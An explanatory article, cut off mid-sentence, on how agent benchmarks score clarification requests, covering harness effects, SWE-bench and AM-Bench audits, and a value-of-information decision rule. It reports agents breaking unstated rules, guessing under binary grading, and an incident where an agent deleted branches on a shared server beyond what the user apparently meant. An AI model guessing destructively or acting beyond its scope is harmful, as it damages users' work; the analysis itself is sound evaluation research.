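# Agent benchmarks that reward finishing tasks without asking for help

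## What an agent benchmark is, and what makes a task incomplete

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers and AI companies use these benchmarks to compare how well AI agents do practical work, such as repairing a bug, writing a database query or changing a server's settings. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and uses tools like a shell (a program that takes typed commands), a code editor or a database.

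Benchmark tasks usually come with full instructions, but real users often leave something out of their requests. A colleague given an incomplete request would sometimes ask about the missing part before starting. Whether an agent should also ask depends on what is missing and who could supply it. The design of a benchmark determines whether it records the question.

### The agent and its harness

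A language model only produces text. The harness is the software that turns this text into action. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the loop that coding agents share. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the turn is over. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI work this way, as does OpenCode, a harness that can run models from different companies.

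The harness also determines whether the agent can ask anyone a question. A model can always write a question, but it won't get an answer unless the harness shows the question to a person, waits, and returns the reply. Several harnesses now include a tool for this. GitHub (2026) added one to Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, so that the agent can confirm its assumptions about a feature before writing any code. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar tool that lets the agent pause its research and ask for missing information.

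The harness can change how often the same model asks for clarification. Ji and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini the same set of instructions in two harnesses. The model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's own Codex harness and in 10.5% under OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a dry run. The researchers suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option, but they did not test this, and the two harnesses also differ in other ways. The difference was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which asked in 44.5% of runs under Claude Code and 38.3% under OpenCode. A benchmark result therefore describes a model and a harness together, as Anthropic's January 2026 guide for developers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says in its definitions.

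### The parts of a benchmark task

A task has an instruction, an environment and a checker, and the results of many tasks make up a score. The instruction is the text the agent receives. The environment is everything the agent can inspect or change, such as files, programs and data. Testers normally reset it before every attempt. The checker is the program or set of tests that determines whether the final result of a run passes.

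SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, is one example. Each instruction is a report of a problem in a public Python project, and the environment contains the project's code. The checker runs the project's tests, and the agent's change passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The score is the share of tasks the agent passes. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers often repeat each task and report pass@k, the share of tasks the agent passes at least once in k attempts.

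Anthropic's guide distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records every message and tool call, from the outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic advises developers to prefer grading what the agent produced over grading the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. This is sound advice for measuring whether an agent can do the work, but it can leave an agent without credit for asking the user a question. The question appears in the transcript, but if nobody replies, it does not change the outcome, so a checker that inspects only files and databases cannot give credit for it.

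### Complete, underspecified, ambiguous, contradictory

An instruction is complete when it contains, together with the environment, everything the agent needs to do what the user wants. For example, "If the parser fails, return an empty list" is complete. Three other states recur in the literature. The examples here come from software tasks in HiL-Bench, a benchmark that Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues built by planting gaps in tasks that were previously clear (*HIL-BENCH*, 2026).

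- An underspecified instruction lacks information that the agent needs. The parser must return a fallback value when it fails, and no value appears anywhere.
- An ambiguous instruction fits two or more interpretations that lead to different results. The program must handle one part of a version number "appropriately", and it could reasonably strip that part, normalise it or leave it to another component.
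- A contradictory instruction contains demands that no solution can satisfy together. One requirement gives administrators a special privilege, and guidance from another source denies it.

Of the 1,131 gaps in HiL-Bench, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. These shares reflect choices in the benchmark's design, so they don't show how often each fault occurs in real work. The earlier *HumanEvalComm* (2024) used the same three categories under slightly different names. A software engineer rewrote short programming problems by hand to make them incomplete, ambiguous or inconsistent. Orchid divides ambiguity further into lexical, syntactic, semantic and vagueness-related forms, according to *ICAE-Bench* (2026).

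These categories overlap. In one case that Trinh and colleagues classify as ambiguous, one requirement is that the screen follow every update to a default country, and another is that the program ignore such updates after the page has loaded. This could equally count as a contradiction. Ji and colleagues use "underspecified" for any instruction that leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated, which covers many cases that are ambiguous in the narrower sense. The narrower sense is still useful because an agent given an ambiguous instruction can often name the candidates and ask which one the user means, while with a missing value there may be no list to choose from.

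An instruction can also tell an agent everything the user cares about but omit something the checker requires. Anthropic's guide gives an example from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. If a task calls for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place, an agent can fail "through no fault of its own", even if the user would accept the script anywhere. Anthropic treats such a gap as a defect of the test and recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Benchmark designers who follow this rule deliberately remove most of the reasons an agent would have to ask for help. A gap that the makers of a newer benchmark leave on purpose is not a defect, provided that somebody has the answer and the agent can reach them.

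How much a gap matters also depends on the size of the job. In a small repair, a wrong assumption usually affects one patch. When an agent builds a whole project from nothing, as in *ICAE-Bench*, a missing requirement can affect the architecture, the public interfaces and the choice of software the project depends on.

### Gaps that looking can close

A missing detail in an instruction does not by itself justify a question. A user who writes "fix the failing test" has not named the test, but the agent can find it by running the test suite, so asking would waste the user's time. By contrast, if a new feature could favour either speed or low memory use, the agent may read every file in the project and still not know which the user prefers, because the user has not written the preference down.

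OpenAI's Codex team made this distinction a rule in January 2026. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a change to the prompt for Codex's planning mode, separates discoverable facts from preferences and trade-offs. When the model needs a fact about the code, it must search the likely places first. It may then ask only if several plausible candidates remain, if the search finds nothing and it still needs an identifier, or if the question turns out to be about what the user wants from the product. It should raise preferences early, with a few options and a recommended default.

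Trinh and colleagues use the term "selective escalation" for the skill of recognising, in the middle of a task, that neither exploration nor inference will close a gap. To test it, they accepted a gap only if its resolution appeared nowhere in the environment and an agent could not realistically find the answer by search or luck. In real projects, though, an old email, a code comment or the date of the last change may favour one answer without settling it, and the agent then has to judge whether the evidence is good enough for the action at hand.

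Looking through the project can also reveal a gap in an instruction, which may seem clear until the agent finds two things that match it.

### Three kinds of help request

A help request is any message in which an agent asks a person for information, a decision or permission before continuing.

An agent asks a clarifying question when it needs information about the task, such as which database a new project should use. It requests permission for an action it has already chosen, such as deleting files. Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, *Handle approvals and user input*, treats these as the two situations in which Claude asks the user for input. According to OpenAI, an approval policy in Codex controls when the agent must stop and ask before acting. Such a policy can stop an agent even when its instructions are clear. It can also leave a misunderstanding uncorrected, because a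 user who approves a deletion without reading the list of files hasn't told the agent which ones to delete.

The agent can also hand the task back by stopping work, explaining what prevents it from continuing, and leaving the decision to the user. This ends the run, whereas a clarifying question keeps it open for a reply. Stopping without an explanation is not a help request, because the user doesn't learn what to supply.

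In practice the messages are hard to sort. Ji and colleagues switched off permission prompts in their tests and looked at runs in which the agent took no action. They had a language model classify the final message of each run as a question, a refusal or a deferral (a plan, dry run or other stop without a clear question). A human annotator then labelled 100 of these messages without seeing the model's labels, and counted 51 as questions. The model had labelled six of those as refusals. Overall agreement was good, but any count of how often agents "ask" depends partly on how the researchers separate questions from refusals and deferrals.

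### The old release branch

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to "delete the old release branch." A branch is a separate line of development within a project, and a release branch holds the code of one published version. The agent finds three release branches. Release-3 is current, and newer versions have replaced release-1 and release-2. Both older branches fit the description, but the user wants to delete only one. The agent checks the dates, documentation and change history and finds nothing to show which one the user means, so only a person can resolve the ambiguity.

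Deleting stale branches is a routine task, and one of the 69 kinds that Ji and colleagues tested. Their instructions range from giving the target's full name to using phrases such as "the old one". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

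The agent with two candidate branches can guess, by picking one and deleting it; ask, by naming both and waiting for a reply; or stop, by leaving both in place and ending the run, with or without an explanation. The results below assume a strict checker, which passes the run only if the intended branch is gone and every other branch remains.

| What the agent does | Nobody answers | Someone answers |
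|---|---|---|
| Deletes the branch the user meant | Pass | Pass |
| Deletes the other branch | Fail | Fail |
| Asks which branch, and deletes only on a reply | Fail | Pass |
| Stops and leaves both branches | Fail | Fail |

Most benchmarks work as in the middle column, where no one answers the agent's questions. An agent that makes a lucky guess passes, while agents that delete the wrong branch, ask a sensible question or give up all score zero. When someone does answer, an agent that asks can pass, but its score is the same as for a lucky guess. Trinh and colleagues make this complaint about existing benchmarks in general. A looser checker that tests only whether one old release branch is gone is worse, because it also passes an agent that deleted the wrong one.

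Ji and colleagues record separately whether the agent performed the intended action, touched the wrong object or went beyond the necessary scope. They do not treat a run without any action as simply a failure, because in a risky and unclear case "declining to guess is often the safe outcome". This is a judgement about what users want, and a user who left an agent to work overnight might prefer a reasonable guess to a question that waits until morning.

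When a task is missing information that only a person can supply, and nobody can answer questions during the run, does a benchmark that scores only completion favour agents that guess over agents that ask? Could a score give credit for asking in such cases without also rewarding unnecessary questions?

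## How runs that cannot consult a human are scored

In a non-interactive run, nobody answers the agent between the instruction and the scoring. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, two of the best-known agent benchmarks, work this way.

### From a reported fault to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 Python repair tasks selected from the larger SWE-bench. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says a human engineer would need less than an hour for most of them. One task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the symbolic mathematics library SymPy. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks coding tasks of this kind into their parts.

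1. The agent receives the text of a GitHub issue, which describes what is wrong with `nthroot_mod`.
2. It works in a snapshot of SymPy's code from before the repair, where it can read files, edit them and run programs.
3. The harness collects the agent's edits as a patch and applies the patch to the snapshot.
4. The checker runs a set of tests that the benchmark's makers fixed in advance and kept from the agent.
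5. The run passes if every test passes. One failed test is enough to fail it.

The benchmark also holds a reference patch, usually the repair by the project's own developers, which passes all the tests.

If the agent ends its run with a question and no edits, the patch is empty. The checker then tests the unrepaired code, the tests for the reported fault fail, and the run scores zero.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) explains that Terminal-Bench uses a test script to inspect the isolated workspace after the agent has finished. Any sequence of commands that produces the right final state passes. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks in 16 categories, including security, data science and games. According to *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent that comes with the benchmark works by sending keystrokes to a terminal session. A question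 typed into that session would go to a command shell instead of a person.

### What happens when the agent asks

In the benchmark *AM-BENCH* (October 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues left all of the agents' questions unanswered. They ran Codex, for example, in its non-interactive mode with permission prompts switched off. They counted a message as a request for clarification whether the run ended there, the agent carried on without an answer, or time ran out.

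In one of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to set the access permissions of a shared directory, but the instruction did not specify them. The model GLM-5.3, running in Codex, listed its tools, read the permissions policy and then wrote, "Please specify the desired permission configuration and required final action." It did not create the directory. Huang and colleagues recorded that the agent had asked and that the task was incomplete, though they accept that waiting for an answer can be appropriate.

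A harness could instead send an automatic message telling the agent to continue. That would keep the run going, but the agent would still lack the fact it had asked for.

### Why test makers leave the human out

One reason to run agents without a human is the time it would take to answer them. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) graded 53,100 runs on everyday errands, such as choosing a restaurant, all collected in two weeks. The median run took between 1.3 and 2.9 minutes, depending on the harness. If a person had spent one minute answering the agent in each run, it would have taken 885 hours.

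Another reason is that other people can repeat the test, because they start from the same files and run the same checker. However, not all evaluators run the same tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified* because they do not run reliably on its computers, for example because some tests need network access. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

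Fixed conditions also make scores easier to compare. Official entries to the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard must include five attempts at each task and may not change the time limits. Results reported elsewhere can use different settings. For example, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports averages over three attempts on version 2.1, with a five-hour limit. Having a human answer questions would add another difference between runs, since one person may reveal more than another. Huang and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing agents without any replies. A simulated user costs less than a person, but its answers can also vary.

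These advantages would not justify the design if agents regularly needed information they could not get, so test makers try to choose tasks that include everything the agent needs. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 professional developers screened the original tasks in 2024. If the issue and the code together contain all the necessary information, a question only delays the work, and it is fair to give no credit to an agent that stops to ask one. The fairness of the score therefore depends on how well the screening worked.

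### Requirements missing from the issue

OpenAI rechecked part of SWE-bench Verified and published the results in February 2026 in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they found. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

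Most of these faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working patches. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the task description did not mention. These two groups make up about 75 of the 138 audited tasks, or 54%. OpenAI had picked tasks that its model often failed, so the share is probably lower among the other 362. But even if none of those had such a fault, 15% of the whole benchmark would.

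In the SymPy task, one of OpenAI's examples, the developers fixed three separate issues in `nthroot_mod`. The tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. Models often fixed that one and then failed the tests for the other two. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. If the agent's patch has no function with that name, the test file does not load.

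Asking a question would probably not have made these runs pass. A user who reports a fault in Pylint is unlikely to care what the new function is called, and an agent that has read about one SymPy issue has no particular reason to ask about two others. The defects are in the tests, as with the unstated file location in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench example. They show that some tasks were still underspecified after screening, but not that the agents should have asked for help.

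Yao and colleagues have a notation that makes the fault easier to place. They write B(P) for the behaviour that the task description requires, B(T) for the behaviour that the tests check, and B(G) for the behaviour of the reference patch. In a well-formed task,

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G).

The tests should check only what the task description requires. The reference patch does everything the description requires, but it also contains incidental choices, such as the names of new functions, and may include extra repairs. In the tasks that OpenAI faulted for their tests, the tests check some of these choices or repairs even though the description does not require them.

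Tests can also check too little, so an agent can pass without doing everything the user asked for. Yao and colleagues used two AI agents to look for such cases. One wrote new tests for requirements that a passing patch might have missed, and kept a test only if the reference patch passed it. The other rejected tests for behaviour that the task description did not require. Of 4,487 passing runs on five coding benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one of the new tests. This result relies on language models to decide what a description requires. Where a description was unclear, the researchers tried to record a defect in the task rather than in the patch.

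OpenAI had recommended Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as harder than its predecessor, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some of these tasks are too strict, some too vague and some misleading. The 30% includes all these faults, so the share of tasks with unstated requirements could be well below it.

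*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a separate estimate that is closer to that share. It audits the whole benchmark and judges 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable because the issue or the code is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names the original developers had used. This is one person's count, but it points to the same kind of fault as the SWE-bench Verified audit.

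### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

ShellBench applies the non-interactive design to personal errands. Its 100 tasks derive from more than 10 million requests that people made to AI assistants. The median request is 43 words long, and the median workspace holds 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. In most tasks, a language model grades the files that the agent created or changed. The run passes only if it meets every criterion in a written list.

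Koc and colleagues do not say whether the agent may ask questions, and they do not describe a simulated user or anyone else who would answer. They ran each harness with its default tools, so an agent may have had a way to ask. But in nearly all tasks the grade depends on what the agent left in the workspace, which a question in the chat does not change.

The tasks are meant to be solvable by looking through the available files, and four people besides the author reviewed each one. In a task about a dinner for four, a saved web page lists a restaurant as open, but a later email says that it has closed for a private event. The agent can find this out by reading both, and it chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs. However, only 152 runs passed. Another 331 failed solely because the agent had not named all the source files on the judge's list. The user had asked for "the exact files you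 used" for the decision on budget and timing, while the list requires five particular records. An agent could reasonably have thought that fewer were decisive, and it could not ask the user how many to name.

The scoring of runs that produced nothing is more troubling. In 711 runs the agent failed every criterion of its task, which Koc and colleagues take to mean that it left no files. Many of these criteria concern safety, such as not disclosing a private note. Of 362 safety criteria, 170 failed only in these runs. An agent that stopped to ask a question before writing anything would therefore fail on safety as well as completion, although it had disclosed nothing. Koc and colleagues do not report why these runs left no files, so the number that ended in a question is unknown.

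ShellBench rewards asking when the question is part of the work. In one task, the agent drafts a reply to a clinic, and one criterion requires it to ask the clinic to confirm a new time and keep the old appointment until then. The agent met this criterion in 472 of 531 runs. It gets credit because the question is in the draft that the judge reads.

### AM-Bench: the same tasks with less information

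AM-Bench tests agents on tasks that are deliberately incomplete, with the complete version of each task for comparison. Huang and colleagues adapted 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 20 from Harness-Bench, a benchmark that compares harnesses. They then changed one kind of information at a time:

- The goal is the result that the user wants. One complete task tells the agent to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with the goal missing only gives the file's location and some restrictions.
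- The context is what the agent needs to find and use the right inputs. A complete request for a sales report identifies the authoritative data. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources", and the version with the context missing also omits how to submit the report.
- The constraints are limits on what the agent may do. A complete scheduling task forbids the agent to open protected profiles. The ambiguous version forbids only material that is clearly secret, and the last version has no such ban.

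Counting the complete version, each of the 48 tasks has seven versions. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete ones, and the researchers reviewed them. The researchers ran five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses: Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw. Each combination of model and harness had three attempts of up to five minutes at every version of every task, for a total of 20,160 runs.

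The checker always applies the goal and rules of the complete version. A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. It counts as compliant if the agent's action log shows no forbidden access, and as a success if it is both completed and compliant. The results below are percentages of runs. The last column is an estimate of the success rate if someone had answered the agents' questions.

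| Condition | Completed | Compliant | Success | Agent asked | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
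| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Agents rarely finished the task when the goal was not stated. In 80% of these runs, they broke no rule but did not complete the work. This figure includes both agents that asked for clarification and agents that stopped or went wrong for other reasons. GLM-5.3 in Codex had 112 such runs and asked for clarification in 55 of them. A low completion score therefore does not show how often an agent recognised that it needed help.

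The few successes without a goal were also unreliable. Agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 23.8% of cases, but all three times in only 3.4%. With complete instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. When context was missing instead, agents used an average of 166,000 tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), compared with 107,000 for complete tasks, possibly because they spent longer comparing data sources.

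Results with complete instructions were a poor guide to results with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when the instructions were complete, but came fourth and fifth when results were averaged across the six incomplete conditions.

One weakness AM-Bench shares with the coding benchmarks is that its checker looks for prescribed steps. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol produced a report that passed the content checks, but the run counted as incomplete because the agent had not called the tool that lists the other tools and had opened a different dashboard from the one prescribed. Huang and colleagues point out that neither deviation makes the report worse.

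### Estimating what an answer would have been worth

Since nobody answered the agents, Huang and colleagues could not observe what they would have done with a reply. They estimated it from the complete version of the same task. For each run, let J be 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it did not, and let C be 1 if the agent asked for clarification at least once and 0 otherwise. Let F be the average success of the same model, in the same harness, over its three runs on the complete version. The estimated result is then

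J_clar = (1 − C)J + CF.

When an agent asks a question during a run, the estimate replaces that run's result with F, the agent's pass rate when it has complete instructions. Other runs keep their own results. For example, if an agent asked a question and failed, but passed two of its three runs with complete instructions, the failed run counts as two thirds of a success.

When the goal was missing, agents asked in 31.8% of runs. They had not succeeded in 95.2% of those runs, and the matching complete runs had an average success rate of 80.3%. Multiplying the three figures gives a gain of about 24 percentage points, which raises success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the constraints were missing, agents asked in only 4.9% of runs. The matching complete runs had a success rate of 64.8%, so success rises from zero to 3.2%.

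The estimate for missing constraints is low mainly because the agents seldom asked. If they had asked in every run, each run would have received its F, and the estimate would have been 76.5%, the success rate on complete tasks, as it would in any of the six conditions. The estimate therefore cannot show that answers are less useful for constraints than for goals.

The estimate also depends on some generous assumptions. It assumes that the reply restores everything the researchers removed, even if the agent asked about only part of it, and that the agent then works as well as if it had known everything from the start. It doesn't count any rules the agent broke or any time and tokens it spent before asking, or any burden on the person who answers.

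The estimate may be too low in other respects. It adds no credit to runs in which the agent did not ask, although agents might ask more often in a harness that lets them ask and returns an answer. It can even lower a score if an agent asked, succeeded without an answer, and had done worse on the complete version. On average, it lowered GLM-5.3's score in two harnesses when the context was ambiguous. The numbers are best read as a rough measure of how much unfinished work the agents' questions might have recovered.

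### Rules that nobody told the agent

One objection to the zero for missing constraints is that the checker fails agents for breaking rules that do not appear in their instructions. In the scheduling task, the complete version describes one tool as opening private data that the agent does not need. The version without constraints describes the same tool as opening "the readiness profile for this task", and its instruction tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that follows this advice and opens the profile fails the compliance check.

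The agent in this example has little reason to suspect that a rule exists and has been explicitly invited to go ahead, so its failure to ask is weak evidence of poor judgement. A careful human assistant might well go ahead too. The result is still useful, because users do leave out rules that matter to them, and agents will then complete the work and break the unstated rule. Huang and colleagues conclude that users should state permissions and restrictions before anything else.

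The condition with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because the agent still has a warning to interpret. In the scheduling task, the instruction forbids the agent to retrieve secret material and tells it to decide whether it needs the profile, but the tool's description presents the profile as part of the submission process. This gives the agent a visible conflict to ask about. Agents asked in 5.8% of these runs and broke a rule in more than half of them.

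### One harness that asks more

The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked, as it did in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Across the six incomplete conditions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with 10.7% in Codex, 9.5% in NanoBot and 8.5% in OpenClaw. The averages for the five models varied less, from 6.8% to 18.2%. Without NullClaw, however, the harnesses differ less than the models do.

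The effect also depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, but GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). Huang and colleagues did not isolate the feature of NullClaw that leads to more questions, and the harnesses differ in many ways.

Because of this difference, the credit given for asking a question can determine which harness scores higher. In the observed results, where a question earns nothing by itself, agents succeeded in 22.2% of the incomplete tasks in Codex and 19.9% in NullClaw. In the estimate, NullClaw leads by 36.0% to 29.6%. But the estimate does not penalize needless questions, and some of NullClaw's may have been unnecessary. Even when the instructions were complete, its agents asked questions an average of 6.3 percentage points more often than agents in the other harnesses.

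## When asking is worth more than guessing

Asking too many questions wastes the user's time, but an agent that never asks will sometimes do the wrong job. Decision theorists assess this tradeoff using the value of information, which is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do with an answer than without it, minus the burden of getting the answer. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied this idea to language-model agents in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. Agents that weighed the expected gain from a question against the user's effort did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. Their advantage was largest where questions were most burdensome.

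### The decision rule

The comparison needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that the agent's best guess succeeds.
- q is the chance that the agent succeeds after an answer.
- V is the value of success to the user.
- L is the loss from a wrong result, on top of not getting V.
- c is the cost of the question, including the user's time and any delay.

An agent that guesses gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. An agent that asks faces the same two outcomes with q in place of p, and also pays c. The expected values are

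guess: pV − (1 − p)L

ask: qV − (1 − q)L − c.

Subtracting the first from the second gives (q − p)V + (q − p)L − c. Asking is therefore better when

(q − p)(V + L) > c.

The first factor is the improvement the answer brings, and the second is how much better a right result is than a wrong one. If q equals p, asking isn't worthwhile, however high the stakes are. This happens when the user doesn't know the answer either, or when the agent could have found it by looking. It also happens when the user doesn't care about the detail in question, since either choice would succeed.

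Real agents do not know these numbers and have to estimate them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes one way to do this. The agent assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about what the user wants. A language model scores a possible action under each hypothesis, and the probability-weighted average of the scores is the action's expected reward. To value a question, the agent simulates the user's answer, updates the probabilities, calculates the reward of acting on them, and subtracts a penalty for asking.

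The same method can also estimate the value of acting first and letting the user correct the result. For a draft email, this may take the user less effort than answering a question, because they can see at once what is wrong with the draft. Acting first works badly for an irreversible deletion.

### The release branches in numbers

In the earlier example, a user tells an agent to "delete the old release branch" and two branches fit. Suppose the agent has a 1/2 chance of picking the right branch, a 2/3 chance of correctly judging whether the user wants it deleted from the shared server or only from their own machine, and a 9/10 chance of carrying out the deletion without some other mistake. Then p = 1/2 × 2/3 × 9/10 = 0.3. If the user's reply settles both the branch and the place, only the risk of some other mistake remains, so q = 0.9.

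Let V = 1 and c = 0.1, so that asking the question subtracts a tenth of the finished job's value. L depends on what the wrong deletion destroys. It is 0 if somebody can restore the branch in a moment, and it might be 4 if the branch held work that existed nowhere else. These figures are invented to show how the rule behaves.

| Loss from a wrong result | Guess | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
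| L = 4 | −2.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

Asking beats guessing by 0.5 when a mistake is harmless and by 2.9 when it is harmful. The user should accept a question whose burden is up to 0.6 in the first case and up to 3 in the second. Higher stakes also justify less informative questions. With L = 4 and c = 0.1, a question is better than a guess if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points.

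The rule leaves out the option of stopping, which is worth 0 here because the user neither gains nor loses anything. With L = 4, asking beats stopping only if q is above 0.82. If a vague reply left q at 0.8, asking would still be far better than guessing, but leaving both branches alone would be slightly better than asking.

### When nobody answers

In a non-interactive run, a question and a wrong result both score 0, so L = 0 for scoring purposes. A guess has an expected score of p, so it has a higher expected score than asking whenever p is above 0, even if the agent has one chance in a thousand of being right and a mistake would be a disaster for a real user.

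A penalty for wrong results would change this. If the benchmark deducted four points for a wrong result and still gave 0 for stopping, a guess with probability p of being right would be worth p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4. That is negative whenever p is below 0.8, so an agent with a p of 0.3 should stop.

Repeated attempts make guessing look even better. If each guess has a probability p of passing and the attempts are independent, the chance of passing under pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.3, that is 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657 with three attempts and 0.832 with five, while an agent that asks every time stays at 0.

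Of the 0.657 probability of passing, only 0.027 comes from the agent getting all three attempts right. The other 0.63 comes from cases where it passes despite deleting the wrong thing at least once. These mistakes have no consequences in testing because testers reset the environment between attempts, but a user with one copy of the project gets only one attempt.

In practice the attempts are not fully independent, because an agent may make the same choice each time and some tasks are easier to guess than others. On AM-Bench, the success rate with the goal missing was 12.5% for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in three would be 33%. The actual figure was 23.8%, which is still nearly double the single-attempt rate.

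Guessing is sensible during such a test if the agent knows that nobody will reply and that a mistake will do no harm. The score then measures how well the agent works alone, so it is a poor guide to which agent will do better for a user who can answer questions and could be harmed by a mistake.

### The comparison with "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about factual questions. Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, such as an invented birthday, when they could have said "I don't know". The paper compares this to a student guessing in an exam that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

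A binary grader gives every response either 1 or 0, and always gives 0 to an abstention. Abstaining is then never the best choice, because whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, some response has a chance above zero of scoring 1. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of this argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The researchers call the proof trivial, but the condition is common. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine, including SWE-bench, used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They also list requests for clarification among the responses that earn nothing under such grading.

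Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to the instructions. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" loses none. For t = 0.8 the penalty is 4 points, as in the case worked out above. For t = 0 there is no penalty, and the instruction could be to make a best guess. They want established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to adopt such targets because they expect the existing scores to outweigh any separate test of hallucination.

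The exam analogy is limited because "I don't know" ends the exchange, whereas a question can lead to a better result. On the exam, leaving a blank is worthwhile only if mistakes are penalized or blanks earn some credit. An agent with somebody to ask does better by asking than by guessing even when mistakes aren't penalized (0.8 against 0.3 in the first row of the table). Adding a penalty to a non-interactive benchmark would therefore show which agents stop when they should, but not which can ask a useful question, because asking and stopping would still earn the same score.

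The missing information also differs in kind. The model might have learned a person's birthday, but nothing records which branch the user has in mind. Kalai and colleagues mention a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. They accept that their definition of an error does not cover this case, since it depends only on the prompt and the response. Their point about grading still applies, because it requires only that the test-taker be unsure which response will score, but their statistical account of where false statements come from does not carry over as easily.

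Unlike an exam candidate, an agent can also search the project to raise p before it commits itself, and its mistakes can vary widely in the harm they do. Kalai and colleagues considered basing the penalty on likely real-world harm, but judged this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their result concerns the best strategy for a given score. Whether models trained on such scores learn that strategy is an empirical question.

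### Estimating the chance of being right

To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate p reasonably well and weigh it against the costs. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested both abilities in eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families (Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral).

The models had to predict decisions that people had made. In the four main tasks, they predicted whether a hotel guest would keep a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Each test had two turns. The model first made its prediction, then saw it again and chose either to implement it or to escalate the decision to a human.

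In most conditions, the prompt included a statistic about how reliable a simple prediction would be, such as lenders' 91% approval rate for applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this figure to see how accurate the prediction had to be before each model acted alone.

Their cost model is a special case of the rule above. A correct action costs nothing, a wrong one costs c_w, and escalation costs c_ℓ and always leads to the right decision. With q = 1, V = 0, L = c_w and c = c_ℓ, the agent should escalate when p is below

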